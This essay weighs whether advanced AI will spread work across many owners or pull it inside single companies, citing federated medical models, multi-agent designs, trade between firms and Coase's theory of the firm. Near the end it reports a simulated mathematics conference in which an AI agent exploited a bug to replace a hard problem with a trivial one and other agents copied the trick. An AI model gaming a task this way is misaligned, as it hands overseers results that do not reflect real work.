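Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and a rival team both relied heavily on published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had combined infinitely many layers to build solutions that break down, but only under an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to get the same result with a smooth force. Open science let two mathematicians in Madrid contribute to the proof, but it gave them no share in the model or computing power that completed it.

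### What would spread the work across owners?

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) describes AI systems made of limited, specialised agents. Different organisations could own these agents and train them on different data, and the agents could cooperate through contracts, auctions or votes. This arrangement is most likely where outsiders have something that a developer cannot produce itself.

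In 2021, for example, Ittai Dayan and colleagues described a model that predicts how much oxygen Covid-19 patients will need. Twenty institutions trained it together without sharing their patients' records. Each trained a copy on its own data and sent back only changes to the model's parameters. On average, the joint model scored 16% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than models trained at a single site. A hospital that works this way can refuse to take part in the next project, so it keeps bargaining power that it would mostly lose by selling a copy of its records.

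Factories and governments could make similar arrangements with their production records, tax data or maps. But somebody has to coordinate the partners. Hyland and colleagues warn that if coordination requires a highly capable agent with unrestricted access to everything, the result is again a single powerful system, only at a higher level. The partners would keep their data but still depend on whoever owned that agent.

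Specialised systems could also trade. Suppose a leader's chips can produce either 100 chip designs or 100 drug designs a day, and a smaller company's can produce either 10 chip designs or 40 drug designs. The leader is better at both tasks, but both companies gain if the leader trades one chip design for two drug designs. The leader gives up one drug design to make the chip design, and gets two in return. The smaller company gives up half a chip design to make the two drug designs, and gets a whole one in return.

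This reason to trade lasts as long as the leader's computing power is limited. It could keep many specialised companies in business even if one company had the best AI at everything, but it would not make these companies and the leader equally powerful.

### What would pull it inside one company?

Secrecy makes it harder to work with outsiders. The rival team on the fluid-flow problem, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

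According to Axios, the underlying question is whether researchers can safely use leading developers' tools for unpublished discoveries. A large company can avoid the risk by using its own models. A small group has to choose between the best tools and the best protection for its ideas, or run a weaker open-weight model on its own computers.

When AI laboratories merge, their researchers can share failed experiments as well as successes, which rivals rarely do. Google, for example, bought DeepMind in 2014 and combined it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. But merged groups may also come to use the same methods, and then make the same mistakes.

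Cheap agents could replace outside partners. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies do work themselves when buying it on the market would cost more. Suppose an outside specialist charges $50 for an analysis, while a developer could build its own system for $5 million and run it for $1 per analysis. Buying is cheaper up to about 100,000 analyses. If better AI cuts the cost of building the system to $50,000, that threshold falls to about 1,000.

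Self-improvement would therefore weaken partners who sell skill much more than those who own data or equipment that AI cannot easily reproduce. AI could also make very large companies easier to run. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that can talk to every employee, which would greatly reduce the need for layers of managers. But agents could also make it cheaper to negotiate with outsiders and check their work. Genewein and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

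Disagreement within a company's collective of AI agents is a weak check on the company. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they couldn't punish the cheats, and only the people running the experiment could have given them the power to do so.

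Evans and colleagues want governments to have their own AI systems to check those of companies and other parts of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. This would deliberately put a collective of AI systems under several owners, but it would work only if the department could obtain a system good enough to find what the company's AI had missed.
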